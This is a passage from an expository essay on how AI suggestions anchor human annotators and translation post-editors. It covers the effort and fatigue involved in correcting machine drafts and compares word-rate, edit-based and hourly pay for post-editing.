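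In a much smaller experiment, experts were swayed about as much as the online workers. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four specialists in international policy to label interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist labelled one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them, and it was higher with suggestions for all four.

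They also worked faster, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. That comparison leaves out one specialist who was interrupted and was slower with the suggestions. Including that person would cut the average gain from 133.5% to about 64%.

Before this, the specialists had drawn up the list of topics to use as labels. The two who started with GPT-4's list settled on 12 topics, most of them from that list, while the two who started without it settled on 27. Similarly, Farrell's Italian students found half as many ways to translate "there are" when they had a machine draft. The four specialists eventually agreed on 20 topics, so the longer list wasn't simply better. But GPT-4's list had missed five of those 20 entirely, among them policing and surveillance, which the specialists insisted on keeping.

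Warning people about anchoring made little difference in a similar experiment by Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), reported in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*. Six analysts labelled improvement plans written by American school principals. They agreed with the AI 54.6% of the time when they worked alone, 73.4% when they saw its labels, and 71.4% when they saw its labels and were also told to be sceptical because of anchoring.

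### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Researchers often treat agreement between two annotators on the same item as a sign of good work, but annotators who see the same AI suggestion can agree because they both copied it. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, AI marks made raters' scores more alike. The school analysts' agreement with one another also rose, from 0.57 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

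Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's answer contains a factual error. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%.

Now a machine suggests an answer to every question and is right 70% of the time. Each annotator adopts the suggestion 60% of the time, whether or not it is right, and otherwise answers as before. Each is now right less often:

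accuracy = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74

Their agreement depends on how many of them adopted the suggestion.

| Who adopts the suggestion | Share of questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 100% |
| Only one | 48% | 62% |
| Neither | 16% | 68% |

The 62% in the middle row is the chance that the machine and an independent annotator are both right (0.7 × 0.8) or both wrong (0.3 × 0.2). Weighting each row by its share of the questions gives the total:

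agreement = 0.36 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.62 + 0.16 × 0.68 = 0.77

Agreement has risen from 68% to 77%, while accuracy has fallen from 80% to 74%. Both annotators are now wrong on 14% of the questions, up from 4%. A supervisor who rechecks only the questions on which they disagree will miss these errors, and a reward model trained on the labels would treat them as correct.

The same arithmetic gives a better result when the machine is more accurate. If its suggestions are right 90% of the time, agreement rises to 82% and accuracy to 86%. Agreement rises in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell which case she is in.

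The example also assumes that the annotators adopt good and bad suggestions equally often. If they adopted bad ones less often than good ones, even a fairly poor machine could help them.

### Accepting wrong suggestions and rejecting right ones

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people tell good suggestions from bad ones. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten greenhouse gas emissions tables from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The workers marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, without an AI, and modelled the errors on those that language models make. They had the correct figures from experts.

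A worker can fail in two ways. Undercorrection means leaving a wrong suggestion unchanged, and overcorrection means changing a right one:

undercorrection rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

overcorrection rate = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

The researchers calculated these rates from the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure and three with a right one. Someone who accepts one of the four wrong figures and rejects one of the three right ones has an undercorrection rate of 25% and an overcorrection rate of 33%. She handles five of the seven correctly, so her accuracy is 71%.

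Some workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the correct one. The extra step made people less willing to reject figures, so they accepted more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the right ones.

The paper's abstract and results differ on whether this did any harm. According to the abstract, the extra step reduced people's engagement and led them to accept more errors. In the raw results, however, people who had to type the correction were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%). In the regression analysis, which adjusts for differences such as age, attitudes and time spent, accuracy was the same. The abstract of the later journal version (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) still mentions only the accepted errors.

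On the most cautious reading, the extra step changed which mistakes people made but had little effect on how many. This balance depends on how often the machine is right. People who are reluctant to reject its suggestions avoid a good deal of overcorrection when most of them are right, but let more errors through when many are wrong.

The mixture of suggestions also matters for the finding about workers' attitudes to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with a favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics rejected more right figures but were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

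But four of the seven figures were wrong, so a worker who rejected all of them would have scored 57%, and one who accepted all of them would have scored 43%. This gave sceptical workers an advantage that they might lose with a reliable AI.

Offering the most accurate tenth of the workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or have seemed out of reach.

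It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This seems to conflict with the translators' drop from 84% to 73% after a visible mistake, but the translators had just read obvious nonsense, and Zouhar and colleagues looked only at the next document. Nobody told Beck's workers that the first three suggestions were wrong, and some presumably never noticed.

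How often workers caught an error depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of wrong digits in the suggested figure, and about 77% of real figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The last figure is lower than the 50% that guessing would give. People who weren't sure probably tended to let the suggestion stand. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, though, so these people might have chosen the same wrong figures on their own. Lack of knowledge also led workers to reject a correct suggestion. They could see that it was right only if they knew that companies have two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and just 21% accepted it.

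### Why the conclusions differ

Zouhar and colleagues recommend AI assistance and Schroeder and colleagues warn against relying on people to check it, but their results differ less than their recommendations. The translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study kept most of the AI's marks and recorded three times as many errors as unaided raters. They too were heavily influenced if influence is measured only by how far they moved towards the AI's judgments. Zouhar and colleagues instead tested whether the translators still noticed errors that the AI had left unmarked, and found that they did.

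The translators were also better placed to resist anchoring, because they were professionals who could compare the German with the English, and most of them would recognise a serious error. People seem to do best when they have both a clear right answer to check against and the expertise to check it. The policy specialists had the expertise, but nothing in a transcript settles whether a paragraph is really about "academia", so a plausible label is hard to reject. The emissions tables did have right answers, but many of the workers didn't know the rules well enough to find them.

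The GPT-4 program that marked the translations was also designed to mark too much rather than too little. A rater can remove a false alarm by looking at one highlighted phrase, but to find an error the program missed, she has to compare the whole segment with the source. The translators deleted the program's mark 28% of the time when it had marked a single error, and added at least one error 12% of the time when it had marked none.

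Those unmarked segments had an average score of 95, so most of them were probably fine, but some raters may also have seen no marks in a sentence and moved on without checking it carefully. Over-marking makes raters less likely to miss errors, but a rater who keeps a doubtful mark because deleting it feels presumptuous will give the translation a lower score than it deserves.

None of these researchers varied expertise, the kind of task and over-marking within one experiment, so this explanation fits the results but remains untested.

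### When the question is which answer is better

Preference labels mix questions of fact with questions of taste. An annotator who compares two answers to the pasta question can look up whether water boils at a higher or lower temperature in the mountains. She has to decide for herself whether a paragraph about pasta in Italian life is charming or a waste of time, and an AI verdict could sway her more easily on that judgment than on the boiling point.

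An experiment on hiring suggests how far people might follow a machine when they choose between options. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that people who chose job candidates without help showed little bias. When they saw recommendations from a simulated, severely biased AI, they followed its picks about 90% of the time. The researchers had built in the bias, so the quality of the recommendations can't explain the change. Choosing a candidate differs from comparing two chatbot answers, but in both cases a person picks from a few options and may never find out whether they picked well.

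The best case for helping annotators with AI comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the makers of a set of reward models. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, labelled pairs of answers for the company Skywork AI. For each pair, language models had drafted a description of what a good answer would need and a guideline for choosing. The annotators could use search engines and other language models but had to make the final decision themselves. For many factual questions, a model had already judged each answer correct or incorrect before the annotator read it.

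To test the value of this help, the researchers took a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks and trained it further on labels the same annotators had made with different amounts of help.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also the AI-written descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 74.2 |

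The right-hand column measures how well the trained reward model performed. It does not directly measure how often the annotators were right. The reward model's performance is arguably what matters to a developer, but Liu and colleagues note that most of the benchmarks' labels were generated automatically. If annotators who use language models pick up the models' preferences, a reward model trained on their labels could do better on such benchmarks partly for that reason.

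The annotators also labelled different pairs at each level of help. The researchers had checked that the three groups of pairs produced reward models within 0.6 points of one another. The first increase in the table, 0.7 points, is therefore barely larger than the difference the pairs alone might cause. The second increase, 2.1 points, is more convincing.

Liu and colleagues also checked several ways of labelling against their own reference labels. On objective questions, people working without language models matched the reference 81% of the time, language models alone 75%, and a combination of the two 87%. On subjective questions, the figures were 76%, 63% and 77%.

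The comparison is partly circular, because annotators were allowed to use language models when they made the reference labels. That should favour the combination on both kinds of question, yet it beat unaided people by six points on questions with a fact to check and by only one point on the others.

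## Effort, attention and fatigue: why correcting can tire people and which errors they miss

Checking a machine's work takes effort, and an annotator may put less into her fortieth answer of the day than into her first. Translation researchers have measured the effort of correcting machine drafts for more than two decades, but they know much less about how that effort changes over a working day.

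### Time, keystrokes and thought

The translation scholar Hans Krings distinguished three kinds of effort in post-editing, and many later researchers have adopted his terms. Temporal effort is the time the work takes. Technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving text. Cognitive effort is the mental work of understanding the text, spotting problems and choosing solutions. Researchers can time the work and log keystrokes, but they can't observe cognitive effort directly, so they estimate it from pauses, eye movements or people's own ratings.

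Many researchers and companies use a simpler measure, edit distance, which needs only the draft and the corrected text. The common version in translation is HTER:

HTER = number of edits ÷ number of words in the corrected version

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a word or phrase. Suppose the corrected sentence in the German medicine leaflet is "Do not take the tablets on an empty stomach", which has nine words. One machine's draft reads "Do not the tablets on a empty stomachs take." The post-editor moves "take" and corrects "a" and "stomachs", so HTER is 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33. Another machine's draft reads "Take the tablets on an empty stomach." She inserts "do" and "not", so HTER is 2 ÷ 9, or 0.22.

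The clumsy draft has the higher HTER, but its errors are obvious even to someone who knows no German. The fluent draft reads like a normal instruction, since people do take some medicines on an empty stomach. The post-editor will find the error only if she compares the draft closely with the German, which may take longer than fixing the clumsy one. Similarly, the translators of the Vonnegut story pressed fewer than half as many keys when they post-edited but took about as long.

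### Which machine errors take the most work

*Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact on Post-editing* (Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues, 2017) compared several measures of effort on the same sentences. Thirteen professional translators and ten master's students in Ghent post-edited Dutch translations of short English newspaper articles, produced by Google Translate in 2014. They were asked for text good enough to publish and had no time limit. The researchers logged their typing and tracked their eye movements.

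Two of the researchers had already marked the errors in the drafts and given each error a weight from 0 to 4. Only 3 of the 63 sentences had no errors. In one article, people in a Norwegian town "donned shades" when the sun came out, which the machine translated as "vormden schaduwen" ("created shadows"). The researchers classed "shadows" as a wrong word sense and "created" as another kind of shift in meaning.

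Sentences with heavier errors took longer to edit, drew more eye fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) and had a higher HTER. But the measures that rose depended on the type of error.

| Measure | Errors that raised it |
|---|---|
| Time per word | Poor coherence, such as a statement that makes no sense in context |
| Eye fixations per word | Poor coherence, shifts in meaning |
| HTER | Grammatical agreement, shifts in meaning and, for students, spelling |

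Correction time depended greatly on the type of error. In the statistical model, an error of average type with a weight of 2 added about 0.35 seconds per word to a 20-word sentence, or 7 seconds in all. For a professional, a coherence error of the same weight added about a second per word, or 20 seconds in all. These estimates are rough because the drafts contained few errors of each type.

HTER overlapped with the other measures only on shifts in meaning. Agreement and spelling errors raised it without clearly raising any other measure, presumably because translators correct a wrong verb ending almost without thinking. HTER also leaves out any wording that the translator tries and then abandons. *A translation robot for each translator?* (Daems, 2016), a thesis based on the same experiment, concludes that HTER does not correlate well with measures taken during the work.

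On average, the professionals spent 78% of their editing time pausing rather than typing, and the students spent 85%. Otherwise the two groups differed less than the researchers had expected.

*Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation* (Nunes Vieira, 2017) examined what people think about as they correct machine translations. Nine people thought aloud while post-editing English machine translations of two French news articles. Nineteen others edited the same texts in front of an eye tracker and rated the mental effort each sentence took. Nunes Vieira used the second group's results to sort the sentences into three levels of difficulty, then counted what the first group had said and done at each level.

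Thoughts and edits about word choice rose from 0.5 per source word in the easiest sentences to 2.3 in the hardest, and those about grammar rose from 0.45 to 2.4. Word choice was also more common in long trains of thought than in short ones. One participant said, "I'm trying to think what the word is in English for that". A search like this can take a long time even if the translator changes only one word or nothing at all.

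Nunes Vieira found no clear link between effort and the coherence of the text as a whole, but in the Ghent study coherence errors had the largest effect on time. This may be because his eye-tracking participants saw one sentence at a time and had little chance to struggle with the links between sentences, while the Ghent translators could see the whole article. The categories also differ, so a word that makes no sense in its context could count as a coherence error in one study and as a word-choice error in the other.

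### Better drafts don't reliably save time

Both experiments used drafts from before neural systems became standard. Later drafts contain fewer errors, so one would expect them to take less time to correct. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 15 professional English-to-Czech post-editors working on 99 segments from news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation.

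The drafts came from 13 neural systems. For comparison, some documents came with a finished human translation and some with no draft. The researchers scored each system with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a system's output matches a human translation.

| What the post-editor started with | BLEU | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| A human translation | – | 3.2 |
| The system with the fastest editing | 36.4 | 4.1 |
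| Google's system | 37.6 | 4.5 |
| The system with the lowest BLEU | 25.4 | 5.1 |
| No draft | – | 6.0 |
| The system with the slowest editing | 35.7 | 8.3 |

Post-editors made fewer changes to drafts from better systems. They changed drafts from the weakest system the most, but spent less time than average on them. For six of the 13 systems, post-editing took at least as long as translating without a draft. Across all the systems, an extra BLEU point was associated with a very slight increase in editing time. Among the best eight, it was associated with a decrease of half a second per word, but Zouhar and colleagues warn against reading much into either figure.

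Noise partly explains the weak link between quality and editing time. Only one person edited each system's version of a given document, so a slow editor could make a good system look slow. The researchers also had to guess which long pauses were breaks, and capped thinking time at ten seconds per word. Even so, a strong link should have shown up more clearly. The time saved also seems to depend on the language and subject. *DivEMT* (2022) concludes from its review of earlier research that productivity gains from neural drafts hardly generalise across language pairs or fields.

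A second stage of the Czech experiment shows how few edits a serious error may need. Seventeen other professionals reviewed the finished texts, along with one system's unedited output. They changed the unedited output less than they changed some of the edited versions, yet the errors they marked in it added up to 0.83 severity points per sentence, compared with an average of 0.51. Judging the unedited output only by how much the reviewers changed would therefore have overrated its quality.

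### The errors that people leave in

Neural drafts are more fluent than statistical ones, and researchers have worried that this makes the remaining errors harder to see. Yamada (2019) made the most direct comparison in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, repeating his 2014 experiment with a newer system. Japanese students of English corrected a machine translation of a 486-word Wikipedia extract about Steve Jobs as part of a take-home exam. The first group worked on a draft from Google's statistical system, and the second worked on a draft of the same text from its neural system.

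| | Statistical draft, 43 students | Neural draft, 28 students |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors left in, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share of major errors corrected | 78% | 68% |
| Effort, if translating from scratch is 100% | 75% | 79% |

The students who had the neural draft made fewer edits but did not find the work easier, though the difference in reported effort could easily be chance. They left about a third of the major errors in place, compared with less than a quarter for the earlier group. But their finished texts contained fewer than half as many major errors, because the draft had far fewer to begin with.

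Yamada suggests that neural systems make human-like errors, which are harder to correct. That is plausible, but the lower correction rate doesn't show that fluent writing made the students less alert. Suppose a draft has 21 easy errors, of which people correct 90%, and 10 hard ones, of which they correct half. They correct about 24 of the 31, or 77%. If a better system makes only the 10 hard errors, the rate drops to 50%, even though people correct hard errors as often as before. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put the same error into a fluent draft and a clumsy one.

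A cleaner draft might also have the opposite effect and leave more attention for meaning. Daems and colleagues cite research on student writers who, when a text was full of grammatical errors, concentrated on grammar and overlooked larger problems.

Errors of meaning seem more likely to survive post-editing than errors of fluency. Yamada describes a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes in which post-editors corrected 85% of the errors in machine translations from English into Italian. They fixed problems of fluency, but a relatively high number of accuracy errors remained. An editor has reason to stop at a sentence that reads badly, but no reason to stop at a fluent mistranslation unless she checks it against the source.

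### Tired, bored or unwilling

Effort is what a person puts into the work at a given moment, while fatigue builds up as the work goes on. Mao's *Differentiated Measurements for Fatigue and Demotivation in Translation Process* defines fatigue as physical and mental weariness caused by working for a long time without a break. A post-editor can put great effort into her first sentence of the morning without being tired, and be exhausted by late afternoon while correcting easy ones.

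Demotivation is a lack of willingness to do the task. According to Mao, it can set in at any point, even before the work begins, whereas fatigue develops only after a long time on the task. Boredom is one cause of demotivation. The three states are easy to confuse because tired and bored translators may both lose focus and do worse work. A break should help a tired translator, but a bored one may need a different task.

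Physical signs can help distinguish fatigue from demotivation. In studies outside translation, fatigue tends to come with drowsiness, tired muscles and more activity in the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action, while demotivation tends to come with less of that activity. But most of these signs have several possible causes. A smaller pupil can indicate fatigue, but pupil size also changes with light, coffee and the difficulty of the text.

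Falling performance isn't a reliable sign of fatigue either, because people often try harder as they tire. Their work can stay as good for some time while they feel steadily worse. When the extra effort becomes too much, they may lower their goals instead. A post-editor might then stop checking each sentence against the source and read only the translation. The text would still look finished, and she might work faster.

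### What short experiments can't show

Researchers have mostly tried to keep fatigue out of their experiments. Mao concluded in 2022 that translation studies all tried to control for it but had not measured it. Rojo López, Vicente López and Tangsgaard Hvelplund used a text of 191 words in *Measuring cognitive effort in post-editing* (2024), partly so that the participants wouldn't tire, and texts of under 200 words are normal in eye-tracking research on translation. At a typical speed of about 500 words an hour, translating 200 words from scratch takes about 24 minutes. Mao cites a study in which people did ordinary computer work for an hour and their eye movements began to show fatigue after 30 to 40 minutes. If translators are similar, many experiments end before fatigue begins.

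The Ghent participants worked for longer, handling four articles of about 155 words in each of two sessions, and could take breaks. They post-edited last in the first session and first in the second, so any tiredness would affect post-editing and translation from scratch about equally. This makes the comparison between the two fairer, but the averages then provide no information about tiredness.

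The researchers asked the participants afterwards which method was less tiring. The professionals were split about evenly between post-editing, translating from scratch and no difference. Only one of the ten students chose translating from scratch. The eye-tracking results also suggested that post-editing took less mental effort, and it was faster by almost a second per word. These results give little support to the common complaint that correcting machine drafts is more tiring than translating. But the participants post-edited for only a few short stretches, and a task can be pleasant for half an hour but not for a week.

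*Investigating differences between translation sessions and intervals using keystroke logging* (González, 2026) is one of the few experiments with longer texts. Spanish students translated three texts of 814 to 965 words from scratch, each in two one-hour sessions at least three hours apart. They wrote faster in the second session. By then they had rested and knew the text and its vocabulary, so the result is better evidence about practice than about fatigue. Their speed also doesn't show whether they were still noticing their mistakes, and they had no machine draft to check.

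Psychologists have studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Post-editing becomes somewhat more like this task as drafts improve, because serious errors are further apart. But post-editors also read, think and make small changes all the time, which may help them stay alert, so it isn't clear how far Mackworth's result applies to post-editing.

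### What to expect of annotators

If annotators resemble post-editors, the number of changes they make will be a poor measure of their effort. An annotator who replaces "higher" with "lower" in the answer about pasta has changed one word, but she may have spent several minutes finding out how air pressure affects boiling. Another who corrects ten commas has made more changes with less thought.

Annotators should mostly miss false statements that are well written. This fits the experiment with emissions tables, in which workers caught most wrong digits but missed most errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to find. As models improve, annotators may catch a smaller share of the errors while approving better answers overall, as Yamada's students did. A developer who looked only at the share of errors caught would wrongly conclude that the annotators had become careless.

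Time limits should make these problems worse. Suppose an annotator has five minutes to compare two answers of 500 words each. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes four minutes, leaving one minute to check every fact and decide which answer is better. She can still judge tone, layout and grammar as she reads, but she will have to take most of the facts on trust. The translation evidence supports this only indirectly, since the experiments in Ghent and Japan and those by Nunes Vieira and by Rojo López and colleagues set no such strict time limit. Post-editors and annotators who work to a deadline may miss more than the participants did.

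The prediction about fatigue is the least certain. Annotators probably become less thorough over a long shift, but none of these experiments followed people through one. In the closest evidence, translators who rated texts with AI error marks edited at a steady rate to the end of the job. But even at a steady rate, what people edit could change, if they keep fixing what they notice while reading but stop checking the rest against the source.

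Researchers could run a better test by planting errors at random points in a full day's work, some obvious and some that annotators would find only by checking, with each kind equally difficult throughout the day. If annotators still found the obvious errors in the last hour but missed more of the others, they would be reading as before and checking less. To tell whether the annotators were tired or bored, the researchers could give some a rest and others a different task, and see which group recovered.

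## Pay: word rates, discounts, edit-based pay and hourly pay

Clients can't see how much thought a post-editor put into a sentence, so they pay by the number of words in the text, changes to the draft, or hours worked. The choice affects how much reason a post-editor has to work carefully, and who loses money when the machine produces a bad draft.

### Three ways to pay for the same leaflet

With a discounted word rate, the agency subtracts a percentage from its rate for translation from scratch. It sets the price before the work begins, regardless of the draft's quality. With edit-based pay, the agency calculates the edit distance after the job and pays more per word for a draft that needed more changes. With hourly pay, it pays for the time the job took.

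Suppose the German medicine leaflet has 1,000 words. A good machine draft takes the post-editor an hour to correct, and she changes 10% of it. A bad draft takes two and a half hours, and she changes 40%. The rates below are invented.

| How the agency pays | Good draft | Bad draft |
|---|---|---|
| €0.06 a word | €60, or €60 an hour | €60, or €24 an hour |
| €0.04 a word if she changes less than 20%, otherwise €0.08 | €40, or €40 an hour | €80, or €32 an hour |
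| €40 an hour | €40, or €40 an hour | €100, or €40 an hour |

Under the word rate, the post-editor bears the whole risk of a bad draft. She can protect her income by checking less, because comparing every sentence with the German takes time and a missed "not" has no consequences for her unless somebody notices it.

Edit-based pay splits the risk between the translator and the agency, but it rewards needless edits. If the draft correctly reads "Do not take the tablets on an empty stomach", she earns nothing extra by confirming it but gets closer to the higher rate by rewriting it as "Always eat something before taking the tablets". She also can't know her fee until she has finished.

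Hourly pay gives the post-editor no financial reason to skip a check, but also none to hurry, and the client pays for any extra time. The client can limit this by fixing the number of hours in advance, but that in effect brings back a word rate. An agency that allows an hour and a half at €40 an hour for the leaflet is again paying €60 for 1,000 words.

Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, surveyed 370 freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland in 2024 and early 2025. Most of those who gave a view on post-editing thought an hourly rate suited it best (59 of 81 in Belgium and 76 of 94 in Switzerland). But Belgian agencies paid by the word in 63 of the 79 cases that respondents described. Swiss freelancers who post-edited directly for clients were more often paid by the hour, in 44 of 62 cases.

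Representatives of eight British language companies, however, considered hourly and edit-based rates the least useful payment methods, in a discussion with Sakamoto and Bawa Mason that Girletti and Lefer cite. They recognised that word rates have pitfalls for freelancers. But an agency can quote a word rate to its client before the work starts, which is difficult with hourly or edit-based rates.

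### How large a discount the extra speed justifies

Agencies justify the discount by the time that the draft saves. Suppose a translator charges r euros a word and translates v words an hour from scratch, so that she earns r × v an hour. A machine draft raises her speed by a share s, and the agency lowers her rate by a share d:

hourly income with a draft = r(1 − d) × v(1 + s)

This equals her old income when (1 − d)(1 + s) = 1, which gives

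break-even discount = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + s)

If the draft doubles her speed, the break-even discount is 50%. If it makes her 60% faster, the break-even discount is 37.5%. An agency that cut her rate by 60% because she was 60% faster would lower her hourly income by 36%.

*Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2019) measured how much machine drafts sped up four staff translators at Migros Bank in Zurich. Two translated German financial texts into French and two into Italian. Each translator had an hour for each of four texts of just over 1,000 words, with machine drafts for two of them. They used their usual translation memory for all four texts, so the gain is what the machine drafts added to it.

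The French translators went from 585 words an hour to 934, a gain of 59.7%. The Italian translators went from 453 to 495, a gain of 9.3%, which is small enough to be chance. If the bank had paid by the word, a post-editing discount of 37% for French and 8.5% for Italian would have left hourly income unchanged. A 40% discount would have cut hourly income by 4% in French and 34% in Italian.

The speeds that Läubli and colleagues report for each translator show how much a single discount can vary in its effects.

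| Translator | Change in speed | Break-even discount | Hourly income at a 40% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, A | +31% | 24% | −21% |
| French, B | +87% | 47% | +12% |
| Italian, A | +32% | 24% | −21% |
| Italian, B | −8% | None | −45% |

These rows are less reliable than the averages for each language, because nobody translated the same text both with and without a draft, so some of the differences may come from the texts. Still, Italian translator B, who would have lost the most, also got the highest quality marks of the four translators. Reviewers who didn't know which texts had started as machine drafts gave all four of B's translations 5.5 out of 6. Läubli and colleagues suggest that machine drafts may help less when a translator aims for the best possible quality. With a flat discount, such a translator earns less because she takes more care.

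The Italian drafts were also worse than the French ones, and the researchers had only about half as much of the bank's own text to train the Italian system. A freelancer on a discounted word rate would have done the extra correction for no extra pay, although she had no say in the system's training.

Rearranged, the formula gives the gain in speed that a translator needs to make up for a cut: s = d ÷ (1 − d). Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* that an agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video after it moved to post-editing. With that 70% cut, he would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said that agencies in her field had cut word rates by about half, so translators would have to work twice as fast. None of the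 four bank translators doubled their speed. Both accounts of rate cuts come from translators, not from the agencies, and they may be among the worse cases.

### Ninety million words from one agency

Data from four people in a bank can't establish what a fair discount would be. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) uses the records of the agency TranslateMedia from January 2019 to mid-June 2021. In that period, 879 freelancers working in 11 language pairs translated 66 million words from scratch and post-edited almost 24 million. Most of the texts were marketing material.

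On average, post-editing was 66% faster, which makes the break-even discount 40%. The gain depended heavily on the languages.

| Language pair | Change in speed | Break-even discount | Hourly income at a 40% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | +130% | 57% | +38% |
| All 11 pairs | +66% | 40% | About the same |
| English to Polish | +18% | 15% | −29% |
| English to Swedish | −7% | None | −44% |

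The Polish figure overstates how fast post-editing usually is. A few jobs had extremely high speeds, including one at 9,721 words an hour, about as fast as anyone could read the two texts without changing anything. Terribile attributes that speed to a technical or measurement problem. Without the 11% of jobs with extreme speeds, Polish post-editors averaged 520 words an hour, while translators working from scratch averaged 544 after the same kind of correction. In most jobs, then, any discount would have left the Polish post-editors worse off.

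The overall gain of 66% may also be too high. TranslateMedia's managers decided which jobs suited machine translation, and they tended to choose well-structured, repetitive texts that were perhaps easier to begin with. The software also stopped counting after two minutes without activity, so the speeds leave out longer spells of research.

Averaging speeds by job is also misleading for calculating income. A post-editor who corrects 1,000 words at 500 words an hour and another 1,000 at 1,500 has an average speed of 1,000 words an hour by this method. But the two jobs take her two hours and 40 minutes, so she really corrects 750 words an hour. In both kinds of work, the averages understate how much of a working month slow jobs take up.

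Edit-based pay would be fair if the jobs that needed more changes were also slower. Terribile measured this in the same records with Kendall's tau, which compares jobs two at a time and runs from −1 to 1. Tau between speed and changes to the machine's text was −0.37. This means, roughly, that if you picked two jobs at random, the one with more changes would be slower about 68% of the time. In the other 32%, edit-based pay would give the higher word rate to the faster job.

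When the count also included changes to sentences from the translation memory, tau was −0.19 and the figure fell from 68% to about 60%, compared with the 50% that guessing would give.

Terribile concludes that the results don't support paying by edit distance. That seems right if the aim is to pay for time, but most contracts instead use a flat discount, which is the same however good the draft is. Edit distance is better than that because it has at least a moderate link with time. A stronger objection is that paying by edit distance would give post-editors a reason to make changes that take little thought, which could weaken the link.

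TranslateMedia had a second linguist revise every text, and paid the same for revising a post-edited text as for revising one translated from scratch. Revisers worked through the post-edited texts 38% faster on average. Terribile suggests that these texts may have needed less work, or that some revisers may have had a lower opinion of post-editing and checked it less carefully. Revisers paid by the word would earn the same in either case.

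### What translators earn

The Belgian agencies in Girletti and Lefer's survey paid €0.10 a word on average for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, a discount of about 40%. This happens to match the break-even discount from TranslateMedia's records. At those rates and the middle half of TranslateMedia's speeds, a translator working from scratch would earn €33 to €82 an hour, and a post-editor €32 to €86.

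The match is only rough, because the two rates come from partly different people and the two most common language combinations in the Belgian sample, Dutch to French and French to Dutch, aren't among TranslateMedia's eleven. In 81% of the post-editing cases and 72% of the translation cases, agencies also lowered the word rate for sentences that resembled earlier translations.

Hourly pay doesn't guarantee a better income. The seven Belgian respondents who gave an hourly rate for agency post-editing averaged €33, near the bottom of the range above. In Switzerland, where living costs are higher, freelancers charged their direct clients an average of 94 francs an hour for post-editing, slightly more than the 90 francs they charged for revising human translations. This fits Girletti and Lefer's main finding on satisfaction, that translators object much more to how much they are paid than to how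 clients calculate it. In Belgium, 49% were dissatisfied with their income and 38% were satisfied, compared with 27% and 60% in Switzerland.

Belgian agency rates have hardly changed since a 2018 survey by the national translators' association, so inflation has lowered their real value. Direct clients paid €0.13 a word for translation in 2018 and €0.12 in the new survey. But a translator who moves from translation to post-editing at the same agency can face a large cut even when neither rate has changed.

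Surveys across Europe differ on how widespread the falls in rates are. Girletti and Lefer report that the European Language Industry Survey recorded its first overall fall in freelance prices in 2024. In the 2025 edition, with 654 freelancers, 57% said they earned enough from freelancing and 23% were considering leaving the profession. But in a 2024 survey by the European Language Council, about 70% of some 600 respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same. Translators who have left the profession don't usually answer such surveys, so the figures on satisfaction may be too favourable.

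Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), a Chinese article on young translators' narrowing prospects, describes a steeper fall. Written translation used to pay 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters and now commonly pays 150 to 200. But the older figure is for high-end work, so the comparison exaggerates the drop. From 2024, agencies lowered their rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time, stopped paying for repeated characters, and moved much of the work to human checking of AI drafts. Some low-end jobs now pay 30 to 40 yuan. The article is based on interviews with four translators.

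Surveys by agencies deserve the most caution. tcworld's *The state of machine translation post editing* reports on one by GTS Translation, which asked 3,300 freelancers, among other things, what they expected to earn from post-editing. Only 212 replied. The article gives a margin of error of about 6.7%, but that covers only chance variation in a random sample. It doesn't account for the possibility that the 94% who didn't reply think differently, or that freelancers answer carefully when the company asking might send them work.

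### The agencies' case, and what break-even leaves out

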